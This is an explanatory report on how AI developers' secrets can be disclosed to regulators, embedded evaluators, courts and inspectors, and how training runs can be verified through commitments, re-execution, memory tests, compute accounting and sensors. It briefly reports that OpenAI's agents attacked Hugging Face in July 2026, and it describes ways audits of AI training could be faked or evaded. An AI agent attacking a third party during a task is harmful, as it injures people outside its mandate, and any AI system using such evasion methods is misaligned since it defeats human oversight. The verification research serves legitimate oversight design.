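The riskiest person to show an AI developer's secrets is an inspector from a rival state, and most disclosure rules can work without one. A government that checks its own companies can choose who receives each fact. The table compares five possible recipients. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff.

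| Recipient | What it sees | Who can leak | What outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Summaries and redacted reports | Nobody, since the information is already out | That the developer told the truth and left out nothing important |
| A regulator under a duty of secrecy | Technical files, usually on request | Officials, the experts they hire, and anyone who hacks them | That the regulator asked for the right files and understood them |
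| An embedded evaluator | Internal data, documents and staff, apart from excluded subjects | The evaluator's staff, especially if they later work at a rival | That the redacted evidence supports the published findings |
| A court-appointed expert | Whatever the judge considers relevant to the dispute | The expert and the lawyers | That the company produced everything the judge ordered |
| A foreign inspector | What the treaty allows, under managed access | The inspector and the government that sent him | That the host didn't move or disguise the evidence first |

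The fewer people who see a fact, the more everyone else has to rely on those people's competence and honesty. A disclosure rule can also give some recipients more detail than others. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and the Commission is supposed to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. The public learns which models are on the list but doesn't see the evidence given to the regulator.

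### Files that only a regulator sees

The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. This documentation reveals far more than the public summary of training data. It covers the model's architecture and number of weights, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, where the data came from, how the developer cleaned it, and the compute and energy used in training. A verifier checking a compute limit could do most of the arithmetic from this documentation alone.

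Article 78 of the Act requires officials and any outside experts they use to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the information strictly necessary for their work, must guard it against hackers and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article also lets them share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. A developer worried about foreign governments might want to limit this sharing.

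The developer keeps the file until the AI Office asks for it, so there is no central archive of every company's secrets for a spy to steal. But the file provides no verification unless the office requests it, and the developer is the one who writes it. The office can test a model directly and appoint independent experts to do so, but outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the office has checked any particular file.

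The form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice marks whether each item may go to the AI Office, national regulators, or companies that build products on the model. Drafters elsewhere could copy this format because it makes them decide who needs each item before anyone argues about whether it is secret.

California's SB 53 relies more on published safety documents, which the largest developers may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text but don't have to send it to anyone, so unless an investigator demands it, only the developer knows whether a redaction was justified. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but only in summary. California exempts these summaries from its public records law.

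A developer could reasonably object to sending its unredacted safety files to a state emergency agency, which has little experience protecting AI secrets from foreign hackers. An official could instead read them at the developer's office and take away only a finding on whether the redactions were fair.

### Inspection rooms in lawsuits

Courts already use this approach when one company has to examine another's secrets. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its lawyers wanted to know which of its articles OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI let their experts search the data under restrictions, on machines it provided, rather than giving them a copy. The protocol OpenAI agreed with a group of authors in a parallel case shows typical terms: a secured room, a computer with no internet connection, no recording devices, and notes that may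 not reproduce the data itself.

These experts can learn much more than a reader of a public summary. They can search the data for a particular article, and what they find may become evidence in court. The newspaper's own managers normally don't see the data, because a protective order restricts it to outside lawyers and approved experts.

However, the inspectors depend on their opponent's equipment. In November 2024 lawyers for the Times and its fellow plaintiffs, who had spent more than 150 hours searching, told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the lawyers couldn't rely on it to trace where OpenAI had used the plaintiffs' articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that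 the plaintiffs had requested. Whatever the cause, an inspection agreement should provide for a sealed backup of the inspectors' results that neither side can alter.

The experts in such cases usually work for one of the parties. A federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert, and the company has less reason to suspect that person of gathering material for other lawsuits. But court inspection starts only after someone has sued, and it covers only what is relevant to that dispute. A settlement can end the case before the experts' findings become public.

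### The negotiations over embedded evaluators

A judge can order a company to open its files, but embedded evaluators have so far needed the company's consent. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with evaluators over what that consent would cover.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a 12 September essay calling for slower AI progress. He said they should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Evaluators then set out their minimum conditions in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed. The evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. At the end of September, leading AI companies signed a one-page White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not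 describe how it should work.

On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. The companies were worried that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

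Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. The people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous, so their account is hard to check, but the companies' replies limit the scope of that account more than they refute it. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports, and a company with broad redaction rights can remove a finding without rejecting the whole report.

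An earlier investigation suggests that evaluators may also restrain themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. They had planned a two-day visit to OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings and said they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. They also said they had worried that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

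Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is developing three levels of access, which Reuters described as follows.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
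| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

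Press accounts differ on whether METR may see the architecture of Anthropic's models. A Reuters story says that model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information "will remain off limits". A shorter version carried by CNA lists "certain model architecture details" among the subjects Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises TechCrunch's coverage, also describes architecture as something Anthropic may redact. METR seems more likely to have some access, since Anthropic would hardly need to redact architectural details otherwise. Both accounts could be partly right if Anthropic withholds the most sensitive details and can redact what METR learns about the rest.

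The difference matters for rules that depend on architecture, such as a ban on models that reason in a form people can't read. If the evaluator can see the relevant details but not publish them, the public can still learn whether the model complies.

UA.News adds that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, and banks can't send them away. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

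Anthropic's levels also combine access with freedom to publish, which a drafter could keep separate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Access to the model ranges from asking questions and reading the answers to examining its internal calculations and retraining it. An evaluator may have plenty of one kind of access and little of another. Two outside organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, so even full access to the model might not have helped them much. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this means in practice.

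### METR's redacted assessment

On 5 November METR published the results of a separate project that Anthropic had begun with it earlier in the year. METR wanted to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

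METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

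METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

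METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, according to thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the public version at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table below gives examples of the difference from the published accounts.

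| Subject | What METR could tell the public | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | The benchmark estimate and its range | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Obstacles to further progress | METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months | The analysis of particular bottlenecks |
| Data that METR examined | A summary, including training compute, headcount and internal surveys | A detailed description of the data |
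| Interviews | About 15 took place, and were consistent with AI doubling the pace | Particularly sensitive topics, which were outside their scope |

Anthropic also refused to give METR a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

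A reader can judge the benchmark estimate fairly well, since METR explained how much it changes under different assumptions. The finding about bottlenecks is harder to judge. METR said its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, so the hidden details evidently matter. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

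Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would also give others a roadmap, worsening the risks that concerned METR. This is a reasonable but convenient argument against publication, because the same redaction protects both the company's profits and the public's safety, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. The argument is much weaker against showing the full report to a regulator that can keep it secret.

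METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

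This comparison is the best evidence here that an outside reader can be useful even when the company keeps its secrets. People who had only the public report couldn't have known that it leaned in one direction, but METR could warn them without publishing the private version.

The heavy redactions show how much a company may remove when its contract lets it remove anything that isn't public. McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators, so the redactions don't establish that Anthropic broke its October promise.

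### Terms for an evaluator's contract

An evaluator would want a short list of things the company can redact. Companies prefer a broad right to redact because they can't predict everything an evaluator with wide access will write down, and facts that are harmless alone may together reveal a secret. A contract could meet this concern by letting the company request other redactions if it explains how a rival would use the information. The list also needs precise wording, because a term like "model architecture" might cover both the number of layers, which few readers need, and whether a model's reasoning is readable, which some rules are meant to control.

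The evaluator should be able to announce every important redaction and say which findings it affects. A company might object that the announcement can reveal sensitive information, and METR acknowledges that some redactions were hard to describe without doing so. The company may also be unable to defend a redaction publicly without disclosing what it removed, which puts it at a disadvantage when it is about to sell shares. The two sides could agree in advance on a neutral description for each type of redaction. That would be better than leaving redactions unannounced, because readers who don't know that evidence is missing will trust the rest of the report too much.

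A right to contest redactions is useful only if the evaluator is willing to use it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with AI companies, METR sent participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. Yet METR says it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions because it relies on good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

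Someone other than the evaluator should therefore be able to read the full report. METR has done this for Anthropic's own documents. METR (2025) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. So a second reader may still criticize a company that it depends on for access.

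METR's redacted assessment also needs such a reader. Thezvi suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report and, if necessary, subpoena Anthropic. Companies can fairly reply that every new reader might leak it, and that politicians have more reason to leak than most. An official with no political role could read the report at the company and check whether the redacted evidence supports the published findings, but the company shouldn't be the one to choose that official.

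Limits on working for rivals are easier to justify than limits on publication. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who moves between companies may pass on knowledge unintentionally. But a strict ban could leave too few evaluators. If each of five companies wanted its own team of six, they would need 30 people who understand frontier AI and don't work for a developer. Comparing companies also requires the same organisation to work at several of them.

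A contract could apply the limit to individuals, so that an organisation may work for several companies with separate teams. It could also make each person wait a few months before moving to a rival's premises. A very long wait would be hard to defend in California, where the company's own engineers can generally leave for a competitor straight away. The evaluator's computers need the same separation as its staff. METR (2026) says it requires hardware keys and pre-approved devices, and that its researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised to access. A company sharing something very valuable would want an independent test of these measures, since this is METR's own description of its security.

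Companies also want time to review a report before it is published, which is reasonable because they may find errors as well as secrets. A fixed limit, such as two weeks, would keep the review from delaying publication indefinitely. METR published its November assessment a week after its work at Anthropic ended.

A company could publish its conclusions first and the evidence that would help rivals later, with a shorter delay if progress is speeding up. Suppose the field's efficiency used to triple each year, and it now makes two years of those gains in one. Rivals would then match a doubling of efficiency in about four months instead of eight. METR's estimate doesn't establish this, because it measures the capabilities of one company's models, but it suggests that Anthropic's redactions could be temporary. A finding that AI research is accelerating should come out sooner than the redacted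 evidence, because it would be much less useful as a warning a year late.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Some of the most useful questions a verifier can ask involve hardly any technical secrets. An engineer can say whether the company has any undeclared training runs, whether anyone changed the date on a safety test, or whether a manager told staff to ignore a result. The verifier can understand the answers without knowing how the model works.

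METR proposed on 14 October that developers should allow private interviews with staff. The interviews would be much less useful if a company employee watched the evaluators, as the two sides had discussed, because people are unlikely to admit to a violation in front of a colleague who may report it. Companies worry that an engineer will reveal a training method, and Anthropic dealt with this in METR's assessment by agreeing the scope of the interviews in advance. Rules could let companies send observers when evaluators handle secret documents but not when they talk to staff.

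Interviews work better for facts than for estimates. An engineer probably knows whether a run took place, but she may not know whether she works twice as fast as last year. METR found it difficult to interpret staff's reports of how much AI helped them, and it had criticised Anthropic's February report for relying on similar answers.

Large violations are also hard to keep from staff. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden training run and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. With ten people, it falls to about 40 per cent. The real chance could be much lower, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, and a company that plans to cheat will choose people it trusts.

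Disclosure depends heavily on what happens to people who speak up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. An engineer outside those safety roles who notices an undeclared run has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but not of lawful dangers. In Europe, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026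 EU whistleblower protections have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

Companies worry that an angry employee could use these channels to give away secrets. US federal law already makes a reasonable distinction. Since 2016 it has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not cover sending the same document to a newspaper or a competitor. An employee who reports a hidden run may not need to send a document, since the date and the name of the data centre could be enough for a regulator to start investigating.

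## Checking a training run without handing it over

An engineer can tell a regulator that a hidden training run took place, but probably can't prove how much compute or what data it used. A verifier could find out by repeating the whole run and seeing whether it produced the same model. That would cost as much as the original run, and the developer would have to hand over its data, code and weights.

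Researchers have proposed a method that uses less computation and is more private. The developer first locks its records so they can't be changed, and the verifier then picks small parts of the run at random. Computers that both sides trust repeat those parts and report only whether the results match the records.

The method grew out of proof-of-learning, a 2021 proposal for settling who owns a model. Proof-of-learning relies on copies of the weights from partway through training, which only the company that trained the model would have. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data and use proof-of-learning to check that developers had trained on nothing else. It notes that developers may hesitate to reveal such records, even to a public trust, for commercial reasons.

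*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to government rules on training and added a way to keep the records secret. Checking compliance with such rules is harder than proving ownership of a model, because a state might spend more on faking its records than it spent on training the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) then designed and tested ways to catch false records. In 2025, Baker and colleagues included the method in a wider plan for checks between rival states. The same year, Harack and colleagues proposed a data centre that rivals could jointly verify and use for private computations.

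### The five steps

1. The developer trains its model and saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The stretch of training between two copies is a segment. Shavit calls the copies, the data in the order used, the code and the settings a training transcript. At this stage nobody outside the company sees any of it.

2. The developer sends the verifier a commitment for each file. A commitment is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from the file's contents. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly work back from it to the file or find a different file that matches. The verifier learns how many files there are and when the developer fixed them, while the data, code and weights stay hidden.

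3. The verifier picks segments at random. It hides its choice from the developer until it has all the commitments, because a developer that knew which segments to expect could cheat in the others.

4. The developer loads the files for those segments onto a trusted cluster, a group of computers that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the commitments. The verifier's staff don't see the files, and the verifier can keep some of its own tests hidden from the developer.

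5. For each segment, the cluster starts from the first saved copy, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy. This is called re-execution. The cluster can also run other agreed programs on the files, for example to add up the operations or test the finished model. It releases only a pass or a fail, so rivals and the public learn at most whether the developer complied.

Commitments can also show when something happened. If a rule requires safety tests before a run crosses a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer can send a commitment each time it saves the weights. These commitments let a verifier later confirm which copy existed when the run reached the threshold and whether the developer tested that copy.

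Fingerprints can reveal a little about the training data. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of a public web page, so a verifier that held a separate fingerprint for each training document could check whether the page was among them. The developer could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each document before calculating its fingerprint.

A dishonest verifier might also write software that hides a message in the pattern of passes and fails. An audit with 300 results can leak at most 300 bits, far too few to smuggle out a model with 500 billion weights, which takes up 8 trillion bits. But a 100-character sentence describing a training method needs at most 800 bits, so three such audits could leak it. If the cluster gives a single verdict for the whole audit, the audit can leak only one bit.

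A single verdict does little to help an inspector follow up something odd. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could see a limited amount of intermediate information, and that volunteers could work in physical isolation. They also suggest that, if AI systems become reliable enough, an AI could do the inspection and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards.

### How much of the run to repeat

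Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, meaning that the declared data and code don't lead from one saved copy to the next. If the verifier checks n segments, the chance that it picks at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance is about 95 per cent.

Suppose the run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer divided it into 100,000 equal segments. Re-running 300 of them would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the original work. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its top speed, performs roughly 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days. The verifier would need about 1,450 of these chips for 30 days, while the developer would have needed about 160,000 for 90 days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the re-run would cost about $2.6 million and the original run about $870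 million.

The table shows how many segments the verifier has to check for a 95 per cent chance of picking a false one.

| False segments | Segments to check | Share of the run | H100 chips needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.03% | 140 |
| 1% | 300 | 0.3% | 1,450 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3% | 14,500 |
| 0.01% | 26,000 | 26% | 125,000 |

(The last row allows for the fact that the verifier never picks the same segment twice, which matters when it checks so many.)

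These figures hold only if the cluster detects every false segment it repeats. If it detected only half of them, the chance of catching the developer with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. The figures also depend on the developer being unable to predict the verifier's choices, and on the cluster running the training code as efficiently as the developer did.

Dividing the run into 100,000 segments also requires a lot of storage. Each copy of a model with 500 billion weights fills a terabyte, so the developer would have to store 100 petabytes, plus the optimiser's working data, which the cluster needs to restart training. With 1,000 segments the weights would fill only one petabyte, but 300 checks would then repeat 30 per cent of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise for future research. The developer would save fewer copies, and when the verifier picked a long segment,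 the developer would repeat it on its own machines, saving more copies along the way. The verifier could then pick a short stretch of that segment to check.

Random checks work best against cheating that is spread throughout the run. A developer that trained on prohibited data in only ten of the 100,000 segments could feed the model about 17 billion tokens of it, and 300 checks would have a 3 per cent chance of picking at least one of those segments. A developer could hide even more with one false segment, by declaring the beginning of one run and the end of another as a single run and leaving out the second run's training before the join. The verifier's 300 checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance of picking the segment that contains the join. The verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough computation to apply to every segment.

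### Catching invented records

Some false records would pass re-execution. For example, a developer could claim that a finished model's weights were the random numbers the model started with, and that the developer had done no training. The verifier therefore has to control how a run begins.

Choi and colleagues propose that the developer calculate a starting number, or seed, from the fingerprints of all its training data. A public formula then turns the seed into the model's initial weights and the order in which it reads the data. If the developer changes a single character in one document, both change completely. The developer therefore has to choose the data before it knows what the weights will be at any point in training, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that leads to the same finished model.

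The other tests rely on models' tendency to predict their training text better than similar new text. This advantage is greatest just after a model has trained on the text and fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore sample the documents declared for each segment and check whether the next saved copy of the model shows the advantage on them.

Choi and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saving 18 copies. They then imitated four ways of cheating.

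| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the beginning of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later copies don't remember the earlier data |
| Invents copies in between to smooth out the jump | The invented copies don't remember the data they supposedly trained on |
| Trains on extra, undeclared data in one segment | The weights change unusually far, and re-execution gives a different result |
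| Declares data it didn't use | Too many of the declared documents show no sign of being remembered |

The memory test missed the extra data, because a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. Re-execution caught it, even when the extra data was computer code making up only 5 per cent of a segment. But Choi and colleagues warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could escape all their tests, and that their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

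These results are good evidence that the tests catch the kinds of cheating they were designed for, but weaker evidence about frontier models, which may be thousands of times larger, or about a state that invents a new way to cheat or combines old ones. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, up to the 1 billion weights Choi and colleagues examined, but weaker near the end of training. The experiments didn't test secrecy, because Choi and colleagues assumed the verifier would receive the data, weights and code and keep them safe.

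If the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data, the tests on every segment add 1.3 per cent to the compute used for training. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the compute needed to repeat 300 segments. Together, the two kinds of test would occupy about 7,700 H100 chips for 30 days. A much smaller sample might be enough for such a large run, but somebody would have to test that.

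Reinforcement learning leaves a more serious gap. The seed depends on the developer having its data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training. An audit that covered only pre-training could therefore miss the stage in which a model learned to reason. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that would help it fake the record, but they don't offer a finished test.

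### Showing that the chips did nothing else

A developer could pass every one of these tests and still have trained a second model that it didn't declare. To rule this out, the verifier can add up the work that the developer's chips could have done and see whether the declared jobs account for it. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form,

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour at top speed × highest plausible efficiency)

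The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP took about 347 million chip-hours at 40 per cent efficiency. If the verifier assumes that a competent developer could have reached 50 per cent, the declared run should have needed only 278 million. The remaining 69 million would be enough for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the example rule. An honest developer would therefore come under suspicion, but a verifier that dismissed the gap as ordinary inefficiency could miss a run of that size.

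Power sensors can narrow this gap. Electricity meters on the servers show how many hours the chips were active, which a dishonest developer might otherwise understate. More detailed readings can show whether the chips were doing the declared job, if the verifier has a reference pattern to compare them with. A trusted cluster can provide one by running part of the declared job on similar chips and recording their power use. A developer might still manage to do the job in fewer hours while imitating the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers need to find out how feasible this is.

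A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers. The trusted cluster can then check whether the declared training would have produced the same traffic. Traffic that no declared job explains would be evidence of undeclared computation. The verifier's staff don't need to see the copied data, because the cluster can analyse it and release only the result.

Taps on the connections between servers have to handle around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so they could keep only a random sample of the traffic. Taps on the faster links between individual chips would reveal more, but chip makers would have to redesign proprietary parts to allow them. The central analytical task is to confirm from the traffic that the chips ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

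Under Shavit's proposal, each chip would take a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and store it on the chip. Inspectors would examine a random selection of chips, and the developer would have to produce a valid training transcript for every fingerprint. For a world with 10 million chips, each about three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes that the verifier has a complete list of chips and that all of them can keep these records.

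These methods make up the first three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification. Each layer could, if fully developed, check both declared and undeclared work.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Chips record and certify what they run, sometimes using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in use | Flaws in chips already sold may be impossible to repair |
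| 2. Network taps | Separate devices sample the traffic between chips or servers | Nobody can yet reliably work out everything the chips did from the traffic |
| 3. Power and other sensors | Sensors measure activity, and a trusted cluster re-executes part of the declared work | Estimates are imprecise, so small runs can escape |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier | A developer can involve only a few loyal people |
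| 5. Staff interviews | Verifiers look for contradictions in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| 6. National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden work | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology. They also protect the first three, because a developer that tampers with sensors or chips usually needs help from staff. The published contributor lists have 287 people for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, though AI could reduce such numbers by taking over engineers' work.

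Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", but the second and third, taps and sensors, both depend on trusted computers to analyse what they record. A state that corrupted those computers could defeat both layers at once. A drafter should therefore be cautious about counting them as two separate safeguards.

### Obstacles and proposed solutions

The table lists the main technical obstacles. Baker and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most of the specific research problems they identified were receiving little or no work.

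| Obstacle | Proposed solution | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Honest results don't repeat exactly | Allow a small difference, or control how chips round and order their calculations | Demonstrated in small training runs |
| Developers can design data or code to pass | Seeds based on the data, memory tests, and restrictions on the code | Partly tested on small models, with no proof against new methods |
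| A tap could be used for theft | Simple shared designs, inspections, and strict limits on what leaves the site | Suitable taps still had to be designed or identified in 2025 |
| Rivals may not trust the same cluster | Divide control of the chips and the building between them | A proposal that still needs building and testing |

Results differ slightly because AI chips round their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The cluster therefore accepts a small difference between its result and the declared one, measured relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If a verifier checks 300 honest segments and wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm, the margin must be wide enough that only about one honest segment in 6,000 is wrongly rejected. But a wider margin also makes cheating easier to hide. In Choi and colleagues' experiments,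 the normal variation was much smaller than the effect of the undeclared data.

Developers may also be able to remove the variation. In 2024, researchers at Stanford made small models train identically on three types of Nvidia chip by controlling how the chips rounded their results. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and received 80 different answers. After it changed the software so that results no longer depended on how many requests a chip was handling, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds to do work that the original did in 26. The company tested a finished model answering questions, so its results don't show that a frontier training run would repeat exactly.

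Dishonest code is harder to deal with than rounding. A developer could write a "training" program that just copies out finished weights hidden in the training data, and re-execution would give the declared result every time. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to follow the standard structure of training, in which one part measures the model's errors and another makes limited adjustments to the weights. The cluster could replace some of these parts with its own versions to test whether the result changes. An AI model could also check for suspicious code. These restrictions might slow down a developer with a legitimate but unusual training method, and the developer may have to submit a second version of its code written for the verifier.

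Taps and sensors create a new risk, because a device that reads a company's traffic could also send it to a spy. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published designs. The developer could scan every device, take a random sample apart, and keep all of them disconnected from the internet. A tap can't read encrypted traffic without the key, but sharing the key weakens the developer's protection against everyone else. A company that accepted a tap could therefore reasonably insist that the key stay on computers it supervises.

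Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about a related device, a secure processor that attaches to each AI chip and can compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version within two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues list only $4.1 million in grants for this kind of device in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware in 2025.

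### Who would build the trusted cluster

The developer needs to know that its files can't leave the cluster, and the verifier needs to know that the cluster's results haven't been falsified. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control between them. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the chips in an inner area. The developer would control the outer area, where it could block radio signals and cables, search people as they left and limit the data that went out.

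This arrangement is harder if the developer and the verifier use different chips. Suppose a Chinese company trained its model on Huawei chips and the United States had to verify the run. The Americans might suspect that Huawei had designed the chips to falsify the results, and the company's code might not run on Nvidia chips without changes. The company could convert the code, but the results would match less exactly. The Americans could also imitate Huawei's chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this would be around 10,000 times slower. At that rate, checking even one of the 100,000 segments would take a tenth as much computing as the entire original run.

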